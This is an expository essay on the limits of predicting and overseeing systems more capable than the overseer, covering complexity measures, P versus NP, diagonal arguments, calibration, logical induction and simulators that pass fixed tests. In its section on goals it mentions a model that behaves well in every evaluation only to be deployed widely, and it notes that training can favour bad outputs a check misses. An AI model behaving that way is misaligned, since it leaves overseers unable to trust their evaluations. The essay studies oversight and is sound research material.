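# Predicting and overseeing systems at least as complex as the overseer

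## What it means to predict, check or steer a more complex system

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging what the system does, checking its work and steering its behaviour. The overseer can be a person, a program or another AI model. For most of the history of computing, overseers could do the machine's task themselves, only more slowly. An accountant, for example, could redo a spreadsheet's sums by hand. This stopped being true for chess programs decades ago, and it is no longer true for AI systems in parts of mathematics and programming. People still have to decide whether to trust such a system's output, how much to let it do, and what to change in it.

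Whether an overseer can answer for a stronger system depends on what kind of prediction is needed, in what sense the system is more complex, and what the overseer can do without predicting it. People who overlook these questions may conclude that oversight is hopeless, because they think an overseer must predict a system to answer for it, and prediction seems to require at least as much ability as the system has.

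### Three meanings of "at least as complex"

Mathematicians often measure the complexity of a behaviour by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This is usually called Kolmogorov complexity, or more plainly, program-length complexity. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

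For a single run, running-time complexity is the number of steps the computation takes, but computer scientists usually care about how that number grows as the input gets larger. As Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), they call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

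A system can also exceed its overseer in skill, which is what most people mean when they call an AI system more advanced than themselves. Skill is specific to a task, and so is the capability gap, which is the measured difference in skill between overseer and system. For example, a chess engine that plays far better than any grandmaster can't fill in a tax return.

A short program can take a very long time to finish. A few lines of code will make a computer count to three billion billion and stop, which takes about 95 years on a machine that counts a billion numbers a second. Mathematicians know far more extreme cases among Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a fixed table of instructions. In October 2026 Jeffrey Ketchersid, using AI agents, showed that some Turing machine with ten internal states, and so only twenty instructions, takes more steps to halt than Graham's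 number, which has more digits than the observable universe has atoms (Aaronson, *Podcast about the Topic*, 2026).

The shortest program that produces a table of a billion random digits is very long, but looking up a row takes almost no time. Aaronson's 2011 essay describes a much larger table, which lists every possible history of a conversation, up to some generous length, with the reply a particular person would give to each. The table would be finite, though too large to fit inside the observable universe, and a machine that only looked up the next line would converse as well as the person does. So a trivial procedure can produce behaviour that looks highly skilled, given an enormous amount of storage.

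When complexity is measured by program length, the less complex of two systems can even be the more skilled one. In a thought experiment in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a programmer with unlimited computing power who writes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. A civilisation arises there that spans galaxies and knows vastly more mathematics than the programmer. By program length, the civilisation contains no more than 400 bits. The programmer's brain counts as "more complex" because it is one particular brain among countless possible ones and takes far more than 400 bits to specify. Yudkowsky also points out that anyone can raise their program-length complexity by taking in random bits, which teaches them nothing.

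A theorem about systems whose shortest program is longer, or about computations that take more steps, does not by itself apply to systems with more skill. Applying it to an AI model that outperforms its overseers requires a further argument.

### Five things an overseer might do

An overseer facing such a system might attempt any of these:

- exact prediction, which means naming the system's actual output before the system produces it
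- a forecast of some property of the output or of how things will end
- a forecast of how often something will happen over many cases
- checking, which means deciding whether an output is correct or acceptable once it is there, without having foreseen it
- training, which means changing the system so that its behaviour moves in a wanted direction

A club chess player can't reliably predict a top engine's next move. The player will get obvious moves right, such as recapturing a queen, but someone who could predict every move could also play every move, and would be as strong as the engine. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, bases his case for the unpredictability of superhuman AI on essentially this argument. He defines unpredictability narrowly, as the inability to precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's specific actions, even when its goals are known. He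 accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. His examples include Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers knew it would try to win, but not what it would play on any given turn.

Predicting who will win is much easier than predicting a chess engine's moves. One rating list puts Stockfish, among the strongest engines, at about 3650 points. Against it, the standard rating formula gives a club player rated 1650 an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(2000/400)), or about one point in 100,000 games. This figure is rough because Stockfish earned its rating against other engines, but the engine is still almost certain to win. The stronger the engine, the more confident the player can be about the result, even though its moves become, if anything, harder to guess.

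The player can forecast how often the engine will win in under 40 moves from its past results, without any insight into chess. If the engine won 150 of its last 200 games against amateurs before move 40, then 75 per cent is a reasonable forecast for the next batch, give or take about six points of sampling error. Such forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 75 per cent chance happen about three-quarters of the time. The forecast is reliable only while the new games resemble the old ones, so a new version of the engine or stronger opponents could make it wrong.

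What an overseer can check depends as much on the claim as on the strength of whoever makes it. Suppose the chess engine displays "mate in three" and supplies White's first move and an answer to every defence. To check this, the player has to go through each legal reply by Black, White's answer, and each legal reply to that, and confirm that White's last move is mate. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, this comes to about 900 lines at most, and usually far fewer, because Black has few legal replies when in check. The work is tedious but requires only the rules of the game. Finding the mate by trying everything could mean searching 30⁵ sequences, about 24 million. The player can't check the claim that some quiet move is the best on the board in the same way, because no short list of variations settles it.

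The player could also help train an engine by labelling thousands of positions as good for White or good for Black. Experiments on weak-to-strong training test whether a strong learner stops at its teacher's level or surpasses it. Stockfish's developers need even less chess skill to steer their engine. When someone proposes a change to the code that chooses moves, volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games between the new version and an older one, and the developers keep the change if the results are good enough. Nobody has to predict or judge a move. This works because chess has an exact score and the developers want a higher one. Few of the tasks people give AI systems have an exact score that measures what people want.

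### Why checking can be easier than finding

The gap between 900 lines and 24 million is a small example of something computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. They write P for the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. They write NP for the class of problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take an evening but checking a full one takes seconds. Another is splitting a large number into its prime factors, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

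Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P equalled NP, people could efficiently find an answer to any problem whose answers they can efficiently check. Aaronson compares this to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one. The logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of the question in a 1956 letter about mathematical proofs. A computer can always look for a proof of n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ strings, but for n = 1000 this would take longer than the universe will last. Gödel wondered whether a much faster method exists.

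Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. Nobody had proved it as of 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, though in late November OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved an algebraic relative of the claim. Expert opinion on the timing has changed quickly. In June, Lance Fortnow, who has written a book on the problem, wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime. By 25 November, Aaronson thought one was not far off (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a certain basic logic problem, though the new algorithm is still far from polynomial.

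November also provided an example of checking a result without having predicted it. On the 20th, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, too soon for anyone to have read it all, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one program accepted the complete proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads, and another, written independently, took about 28 minutes on 80. Aaronson expects that people may need years to understand solutions of this kind.

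People still had to check the statement being proved. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, defines the Riemann hypothesis in a couple of lines, and experts had carefully reviewed that definition. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Without that step, the checkers could have accepted 17 million valid lines that proved something else. The definition is a specification, an explicit statement of what counts as a correct output. Specifications in mathematics are often short, but nobody has a two-line definition of a sound business plan or a harmless piece of advice.

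### Worst cases and typical cases

P and NP are worst-case notions. A problem is in P only if a single algorithm is fast on every instance. If a problem is outside P, every algorithm that solves it is slow on some instances, but those may never come up in practice. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is among the hardest problems in NP, yet an ordinary laptop solves newspaper puzzles instantly. Fortnow thinks AI and other advances already deliver most of the practical benefits people once expected from P = NP, although the formal question is still open and encryption has not been broken. Encryption survives because its designers require problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances, not just in the worst case.

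A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily give anyone a usable method, as Basu and Sabin noted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. Aaronson's example compares an algorithm that takes n^10000 steps with an exponential one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ. The polynomial algorithm needs 10^10000 steps for an input of size ten, while the exponential one needs about 22,000 for an input of size one billion.

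A worst-case impossibility result may have little bearing on the systems an overseer meets. Diagonal arguments, for instance, use any given predictor to build a system that does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and most systems aren't built that way.

Typical-case evidence also has a weakness, because it depends on where the cases come from. The 75 per cent forecast came from ordinary games against amateurs. Chess composers have deliberately constructed blocked positions in which strong engines reported a winning advantage although neither side could make progress. Such positions would hardly ever appear in a sample of ordinary games. An overseer of an AI system can face the same problem without any human adversary. Training that rewards outputs for passing a check favours good outputs, but also bad outputs that the check misses. The cases that reach the overseer are then no longer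 a random sample, and an error rate measured on ordinary cases may be too low.

The question is what an overseer with limited time, memory and skill can reliably do about a system that equals or surpasses it: which forecasts it can make, which outputs it can check without a forecast, and what it can bring about by training. For AI, a practical question is which proposed schemes for overseeing strong systems work only if the overseer can predict those systems.

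## Why no predictor can forecast every system of its own complexity

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no machine can learn to predict everything. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. A computer that followed the right formula would be what Putnam called a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and he showed that no such machine can exist.

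Sterkenburg (2018) explains the proof in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. In the simplest case, a machine receives a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and, before each symbol, gives the probability that it will be a 1. Putnam set two conditions. First, for every computable sequence, meaning one that some program can write out, the machine should from some point on always give the true next symbol a probability above one half. Second, the machine should itself be computable, meaning that a program works out each probability and then stops.

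These conditions conflict. For any computable machine, we can write a program that runs the machine to get its probability that the first symbol is a 1. If that probability is above one half, the program writes 0, and otherwise it writes 1. The program then gives the machine that symbol as input and repeats the process for each later symbol. The resulting sequence is computable, and the machine never assigns the true next symbol a probability above one half.

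This diagonal argument has four premises:

- the predictor always gives an answer in finite time
- the target (the system whose behaviour the predictor must forecast) can get hold of that answer before acting
- the target has at least two options and can act against the answer
- the predictor has to succeed on every computable target, including those that someone builds around it

Carnap rejected the last of these. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence with a special symbol at every prime-numbered position, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted his logic to learn only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam answered that scientists could discover the prime-number pattern, so a formula meant to capture their methods should be able to as well.

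Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction gives up the first premise. It weighs all programs that could have produced the data, favours the short ones, and converges on every computable sequence, but a program can only approximate its predictions. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that anyone who uses the approximations has to decide when to stop and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different computable approximations don't always converge on the same predictions, however much data they are given.

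### How complex the predictor has to be

Putnam's argument does not show how complex the defeating sequence has to be. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) answers this in terms of program length. Its predictors have unlimited time and memory. They output a single guess for each next symbol, and they count as having learned a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it.

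Every computable sequence has a predictor about as complex as the sequence. The predictor contains the program that generates the sequence. It counts the symbols so far, runs the program until it produces one more, and outputs that symbol. The extra code is the same few lines for every sequence. An overseer with a copy of a system, all its inputs and enough computing power can predict the system the same way, by running the copy.

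Some simple predictors succeed on some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. If the record is followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth symbol. A slightly more sophisticated predictor can learn any block of symbols that repeats forever, however random the block.

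But every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. We can construct such a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the symbols so far and appending the opposite of its prediction. The program for this sequence is the predictor's program plus a short wrapper that flips each prediction, so the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most the length of the wrapper.

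One simple predictor repeats the last symbol, and predicts 0 when it has seen none. If each symbol in a sequence is the opposite of what it predicts, the sequence starts with 1. The predictor then predicts 1, so the next symbol is 0. Then it predicts 0, so the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time. A different rule, which starts with 0 and then predicts the opposite of the last symbol, easily gets this sequence right after the first symbol. Flipping that rule's predictions gives 111111…, which the first predictor gets right after the first symbol.

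A predictor can combine the two rules by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, and repeating the last symbol when they are tied. Flipping each of its predictions gives the sequence 1001100110…, which this predictor also gets wrong every time. Someone could add a third rule for this pattern, but flipping the new predictor's answers would produce another sequence that it always gets wrong.

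Legg's main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least about n. Such a predictor can't learn the sequence in which each term is the opposite of what it predicts, so that sequence must have complexity above n. But a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction, which takes only a little extra code. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity can't be far below n.

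Legg also shows that a complexity of n plus a term that grows like the logarithm of n is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts with one whose output matches the symbols so far. It must be given in advance the number of these programs that go on writing forever, which no general method can compute because of the halting problem. That number takes about n bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's length.

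The theorem is about predicting a whole class of sequences, so a simple predictor may still succeed on one particular complex system. However, Legg proves that for any n there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although a program only slightly longer than n bits can generate it. He combines all the shorter predictors in the same way as the two rules above, always following the one with the fewest mistakes so far, and makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of the combined prediction. The predictor being followed is therefore always wrong, so every predictor's mistakes grow without limit.

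Even a predictor that is complex enough may be impossible to recognise. Legg shows that for any consistent set of axioms able to express the claim, there is a value of n above which nobody can prove from them that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. Because this program needs only some fixed code and about log n bits to specify n, it would be a far shorter description of the predictor than the main theorem allows. Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

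### Limits on running time

Every overseer has limited time, and Legg's argument also applies to running time. Flipping the predictor's answer takes almost no time, so each symbol of the defeating sequence takes barely longer to produce than the predictor takes to forecast it.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It implies, for example, that some yes-or-no problems with inputs of length n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n² steps. The proof is another diagonal argument. Let D be a program whose input is the text of some program Q, followed by padding. D runs Q on that whole input, but stops the run before n³ steps have passed. If Q has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. If Q never needs more than about n² steps, then with enough padding D has time to finish the run, so D and Q disagree on that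 input.

D is a short program, but the theorem guarantees that every predictor limited to about n² steps is wrong about D on some inputs that contain the predictor's own text. The predictor could be right on all other inputs. Anyone who can use about n³ steps can predict D perfectly by running it.

Given enough time, even a short predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. Legg describes one that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce once n is large enough, which covers practically every sequence anyone could compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts the next symbol using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols so far. Predicting the 101st symbol takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The sequence formed by flipping each of this predictor's predictions still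 defeats it, but takes more than 2ⁿ steps per symbol to produce.

So program length by itself doesn't make a practical system unpredictable, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are, as Legg shows, practically impossible to compute. But an overseer is still limited by time and data, since a program of a trillion bits wouldn't enter the search until the predictor had seen a trillion symbols, and the search would never finish.

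### People and devices that defy predictions

A person can also try to do the opposite of whatever others predict. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) argued that such a person can be unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. The person must want to prove the predictor wrong, know what information the predictor has, and be able to work out what follows from it before choosing. The person then works out the prediction and does something else. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information either implies a false prediction or implies none.

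He granted that vaguer predictions can still be correct. If someone has 100 options, a predictor can be fairly confident that they won't pick the last one, but this rules out only one option.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the avoider (the person trying not to be predicted) can both finish their calculations. To finish, the predictor must do enough calculation to cover whatever the avoider will calculate, and the avoider must do enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both can finish.

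Suppose that working out what the other side will do takes more steps than the other side uses. A predictor with two million steps can then predict an avoider with one million, because the avoider runs out of time before discovering the prediction. If the step limits are reversed, the avoider escapes. So for any predictor there is an avoider it can't predict, and for any avoider there is a predictor that succeeds. It doesn't follow that there is a single avoider no predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish.

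More computing power doesn't help if the predictor has to reveal its prediction before the target acts. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". Anyone can understand this box completely, but no intelligence, however powerful, can give it a correct prediction of which light it will flash.

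Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the predictor's task as an equation. The prediction P has to equal the box's action, but that action is not-P, so the predictor needs P = not-P, which has no solution. More speed or knowledge doesn't help if the predictor must commit to a prediction at a fixed time before the action. An outside observer whose prediction never reaches the box can foresee that the predictor will say "green" and that the box will then flash red. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that Scriven was wrong to say that the information can't imply the right answer. It can, but the predictor can't announce that answer without making it false. Philosophers still argue about what the paradox means for determinism. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects the claim that it makes a deterministic universe fundamentally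 unpredictable.

The box succeeds because it can read the prediction, not because it is complex, since it is much simpler than its predictor. An overseer can often prevent a system from doing the same by keeping forecasts secret. Secrecy is weaker protection against a system that can work out the forecast itself, but to do that the system must know the overseer's method and have enough computing power. A system with neither could still be hard to predict, but the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect it.

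A prediction can be correct even if its target reacts to it. Herbert Simon showed this for public election forecasts that change how people vote, a result Scriven discusses. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if the published forecast were 50 per cent, and would lose a fifth of a point for every point the forecast is above 50. A forecast of 58⅓ per cent would then be correct. Scriven objected that reactions can be abrupt. If the candidate gets 60 per cent when the forecast is 50 or below, and 45 per cent when it is higher, every public forecast is wrong.

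### Whether randomising helps

A target can make itself hard to predict by choosing between two options with a fair coin toss. In the long run, nobody can guess its choices correctly more than half the time, but a forecaster who gives each option a 50 per cent chance every time will be perfectly calibrated.

A target designed to defeat a predictor can do so even if the predictor states probabilities. Legg notes that the target can estimate those probabilities by simulating the predictor, then choose whichever symbol has the lower probability. He credits the statistician Philip Dawid with pointing out in 1985 that every statistical forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequences. For example, suppose it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50 per cent or less, and stays dry otherwise. Then it rains on every day with a forecast of 30 per cent and on no day with a forecast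 of 70 per cent.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves a result that seems to contradict this limit. In a game where an opponent called Nature chooses the weather, a forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does. Nature can always prevent this if the forecaster can't randomise.

One method uses only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each forecast, the forecaster keeps a running surplus, which is the number of rainy days so far minus the number that the forecast implied. The surplus can never be negative at 0 per cent or positive at 100 per cent. If some forecast has a surplus of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive surplus and the higher with a negative one.

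Suppose the surplus is +3 at 40 per cent and −1 at 50 per cent. The forecaster then picks 40 per cent with probability ¼ and 50 per cent with probability ¾. Rain would make the record at 40 per cent worse and the record at 50 per cent better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities the two effects nearly cancel on average, so Nature gains almost nothing by choosing either rain or a dry day. Spacing the possible forecasts more closely makes the remaining error smaller.

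The two results are compatible because Nature has different information in each. Dawid's sequence depends on the forecast itself. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes Foster and Vohra's game as one in which Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. Nature may know that the forecaster will say 40 per cent with probability ¼, but must choose the weather without knowing whether the forecaster will say it that day. This protection disappears if the draw comes from a pseudorandom generator that Nature can also run. Randomising doesn't help against Ismael's box either, because the box reads the forecast after the draw. Even with a secret draw, Gupta and Ramdas prove that the calibration error of such methods generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts, so halving it takes about four times as many forecasts.

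A forecaster can also be calibrated and know very little. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between a 100 and a 0 per cent chance of rain and is always right. Another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second one's forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that this score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Foster and Vohra's guarantee covers only the calibration part. Against an opponent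 who tries to contradict every forecast, a forecaster can stay calibrated by keeping its forecasts near 50 per cent, but such forecasts give little indication of whether it will rain.

Calibration is still useful for making decisions. Foster and Hart prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run, meaning they couldn't have done better by consistently responding differently to some forecast. Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a forecaster predicts a 2 per cent chance of error for each. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they help the overseer decide whether the system is worth using and how much to set aside for mistakes, but not which answers to check.

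## What a bounded reasoner can forecast about computations it cannot run

### Confident about the result, unsure of the moves

A club chess player can't predict Stockfish's moves but fully expects to lose to it. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. An editor rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story.

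A spectator's confidence that Deep Blue will win a chess game doesn't come from forecasts of its individual moves. To show this, Yudkowsky imagines in *Vingean uncertainty* that Deep Blue has a counterpart called RandomBlue. On every turn, the spectator gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose that on each turn the spectator gives a total of 5 per cent to moves that are in fact blunders. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has an 87 per cent chance of playing at least one. If Deep Blue plays a move that looks like a blunder, the spectator has probably missed something.

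The spectator needs to know both Deep Blue's goal and its skill to infer this. The goal isn't enough, because a beginner also tries to win. Skill isn't enough either, because if someone had secretly set the engine to lose, its skill would make a loss nearly certain. A mistake about the goal therefore makes the forecast less accurate when the system is stronger. The system's skill must also be enough to win from the current position, since even Stockfish can't win with a lone king.

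There is no such uncertainty in very simple games. Most adults know the best moves in noughts and crosses, so a superhuman player couldn't surprise them. A system can also be unpredictable without being skilled. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an AI that surprises people because it searches among strategies they rarely consider, but is less competent than they are. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a system will succeed just because it is unpredictable.

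An AI model's goals are usually harder to establish than its skill. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's goal into its code, but a modern model's goals, if it has any, come from training, and overseers have to infer them from its behaviour. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety theory group, points out in *Returning to ARC* that a model whose only aim was to be deployed as widely as possible would look well behaved in every evaluation, so an overseer who relied on those evaluations would confidently predict the wrong outcome.

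Some weaker forecasts don't require knowing the system's goal. Yudkowsky's example is an alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who recognises superconducting cables in it can guess that they carry power efficiently, because that is useful for almost any purpose.

### Irreducible computations with predictable features

Many computations have no goal, but a forecaster may still be able to predict some of their large-scale features. Cellular automata are a well-studied example. The simplest ones are rows of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that update together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules.

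Some of these rules produce such intricate patterns that nobody knows a faster way to find the thousandth row than to compute all the rows before it. Stephen Wolfram called such systems computationally irreducible, and suggested that this is why complex systems in nature are so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that scientists rarely want every detail. They divided the row into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that worked directly on the symbols. Running the original automaton and then summarising the result had to give the same answer as summarising first and then running the new rule. They found such rules for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including irreducible ones.

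Rule 146 is an example we can check by hand. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. A random starting row produces an irregular pattern. But three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, those five can only come from seven, and so on. So if we divide the row into blocks of three and track only which blocks are all 1s, we can predict them with a simple rule. A block will be all 1s three steps later exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are all 1s now.

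This allows a forecast far into the future without a simulation. For three 1s to appear at a given place after 50 steps, the starting row must have 103 consecutive 1s around that place. In a random row, the chance of this is about 1 in 10³¹. A forecaster can be practically certain that the three 1s won't appear, but still can't say what any single cell will be.

The summary rule discards nearly all the information in the row, and what remains may not be what the forecaster cares about. A yes-or-no question can still be hard to answer. Rule 110, for instance, can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so asking whether some pattern will ever appear can be as hard as asking whether a program will ever halt. Yet *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) notes that even rule 110 has a much simpler summary at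 a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result means that irreducibility doesn't rule out useful forecasts, but an overseer still has to find a feature that is both predictable and important.

### Betting on unfinished computations

A forecaster can give a probability for a computation's output even when nobody has found a shortcut. The usual rules of probability are little help in choosing that number. The definition of pi determines whether its trillionth digit is a 7, so a reasoner who followed the rules perfectly would have to give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner with limited time needs another standard for what makes a probability sensible.

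*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every day, the reasoner publishes prices for shares in mathematical claims, such as "this program outputs 7". A share is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually settles the claims by publishing more and more proved statements.

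Each trader in this market is a polynomial-time program that turns the prices so far into orders to buy or sell. At each stage, a trader's possible gains and losses are those it would have under any assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

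This forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose the market keeps pricing at 30 cents each of the claims that the 10th digit of pi is a 7, that the 100th digit is, that the 1,000th digit is, and so on, but only one in ten of these claims is true. A trader can sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the claim, then sell another. It gains 30 cents nine times in ten and loses 70 cents once, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. Because it waits for each result, it never has more than one unsettled bet. Its profits would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion can't keep mispricing the claims this way. The prices have to approach 10 cents or, if some efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, reflect that pattern.

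The same reasoning applies to computations that always give the same result. Suppose an efficient program can list a series of true claims, each about the output of a longer computation than the last. The market's price for the nth claim on day n must approach a dollar as n grows, even if the theorem prover needs far more than n days to settle that claim. The market's prices therefore extend the pattern in the finished computations to the unfinished ones.

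Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computable market can meet the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and every day searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders can make at most a tiny profit, whichever claims are true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. For the same reason, there is a public election forecast that stays correct after voters react to it, if their reaction changes gradually as the forecast changes.

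This algorithm can't be used as a practical forecaster. The criterion requires good prices only in the long run, with no deadline. If the algorithm adds one trader a day, starting with the shortest programs, a 100-bit strategy might not enter the market until around day 2¹⁰⁰. The algorithm must also check the traders' holdings against every combination of true and false for the claims they trade, and each extra claim doubles the number of combinations. A computable reasoner can, in principle, learn to forecast computations it hasn't run, but an overseer with a deadline needs a different method.

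### Simulators that pass a fixed set of tests

In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a theorem with a definite error bound. Suppose an overseer wants to forecast which of many questions a system will answer wrongly. The overseer has a set of tests, such as "is the question about medicine?" or "does it contain a long number?" Each test scores every question between −1 and 1.

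By this theorem, known as the regularity lemma, for any error e, about 1/e² of these tests can be combined into a simulator that every test in the set scores within e of the real system. More exactly, the difference between the system's true chance of error on a question and the simulator's forecast is multiplied by the test's score for that question. For every test in the set, the average of this product over all questions lies between −e and e. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) emphasises that the lemma applies however hard the system is to compute. The lemma's name comes from similar theorems which show that any complicated graph can be approximated by a simple one.

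For e = 0.1, the simulator can start by forecasting a 50 per cent chance of error for every question. Suppose the system is wrong more than half the time on questions with long numbers, and the test for long numbers shows an average discrepancy above 0.1. The simulator then adds 0.1 times the test's score to each forecast, keeping the result between 0 and 1. If the discrepancy is negative, the simulator subtracts instead. The overseer repeats this with any test that still shows a discrepancy of more than 0.1 in either direction.

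Each correction reduces the average squared difference between the forecasts and the true chances by at least 0.1², or 0.01. That average starts at no more than 0.25, because no initial forecast is off by more than 0.5, and it can't fall below zero. So the process stops after at most 25 corrections, which is within the general limit of 1/e² = 100. The limit doesn't depend on how complex the system is or how many tests the overseer has.

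The overseer can also use the simulator to generate an artificial record of right and wrong answers, by randomly marking each answer wrong with the forecast probability of error. If the set of tests is rich enough, no test in it that uses only a question and its outcome can distinguish the artificial record from the real one by more than e. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues named this property outcome indistinguishability in 2021. They also studied stricter versions, in which tests can use the forecast or even the forecaster's code.

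A simulator that passes every test in the set can still fail a test outside it. Suppose each question contains a very large integer, and the system's answer is wrong exactly when that integer has an odd number of prime factors. If none of the overseer's tests correlates with this, a simulator that always forecasts a 50 per cent chance of error will pass them all. But a test that could factor the integers could assign 1 to every question the system gets wrong and −1 to every other question. The average discrepancy would be 0.5, five times the permitted amount. The overseer could add this test to the set and get a much better simulator, but would then have to factor an integer to make each forecast.

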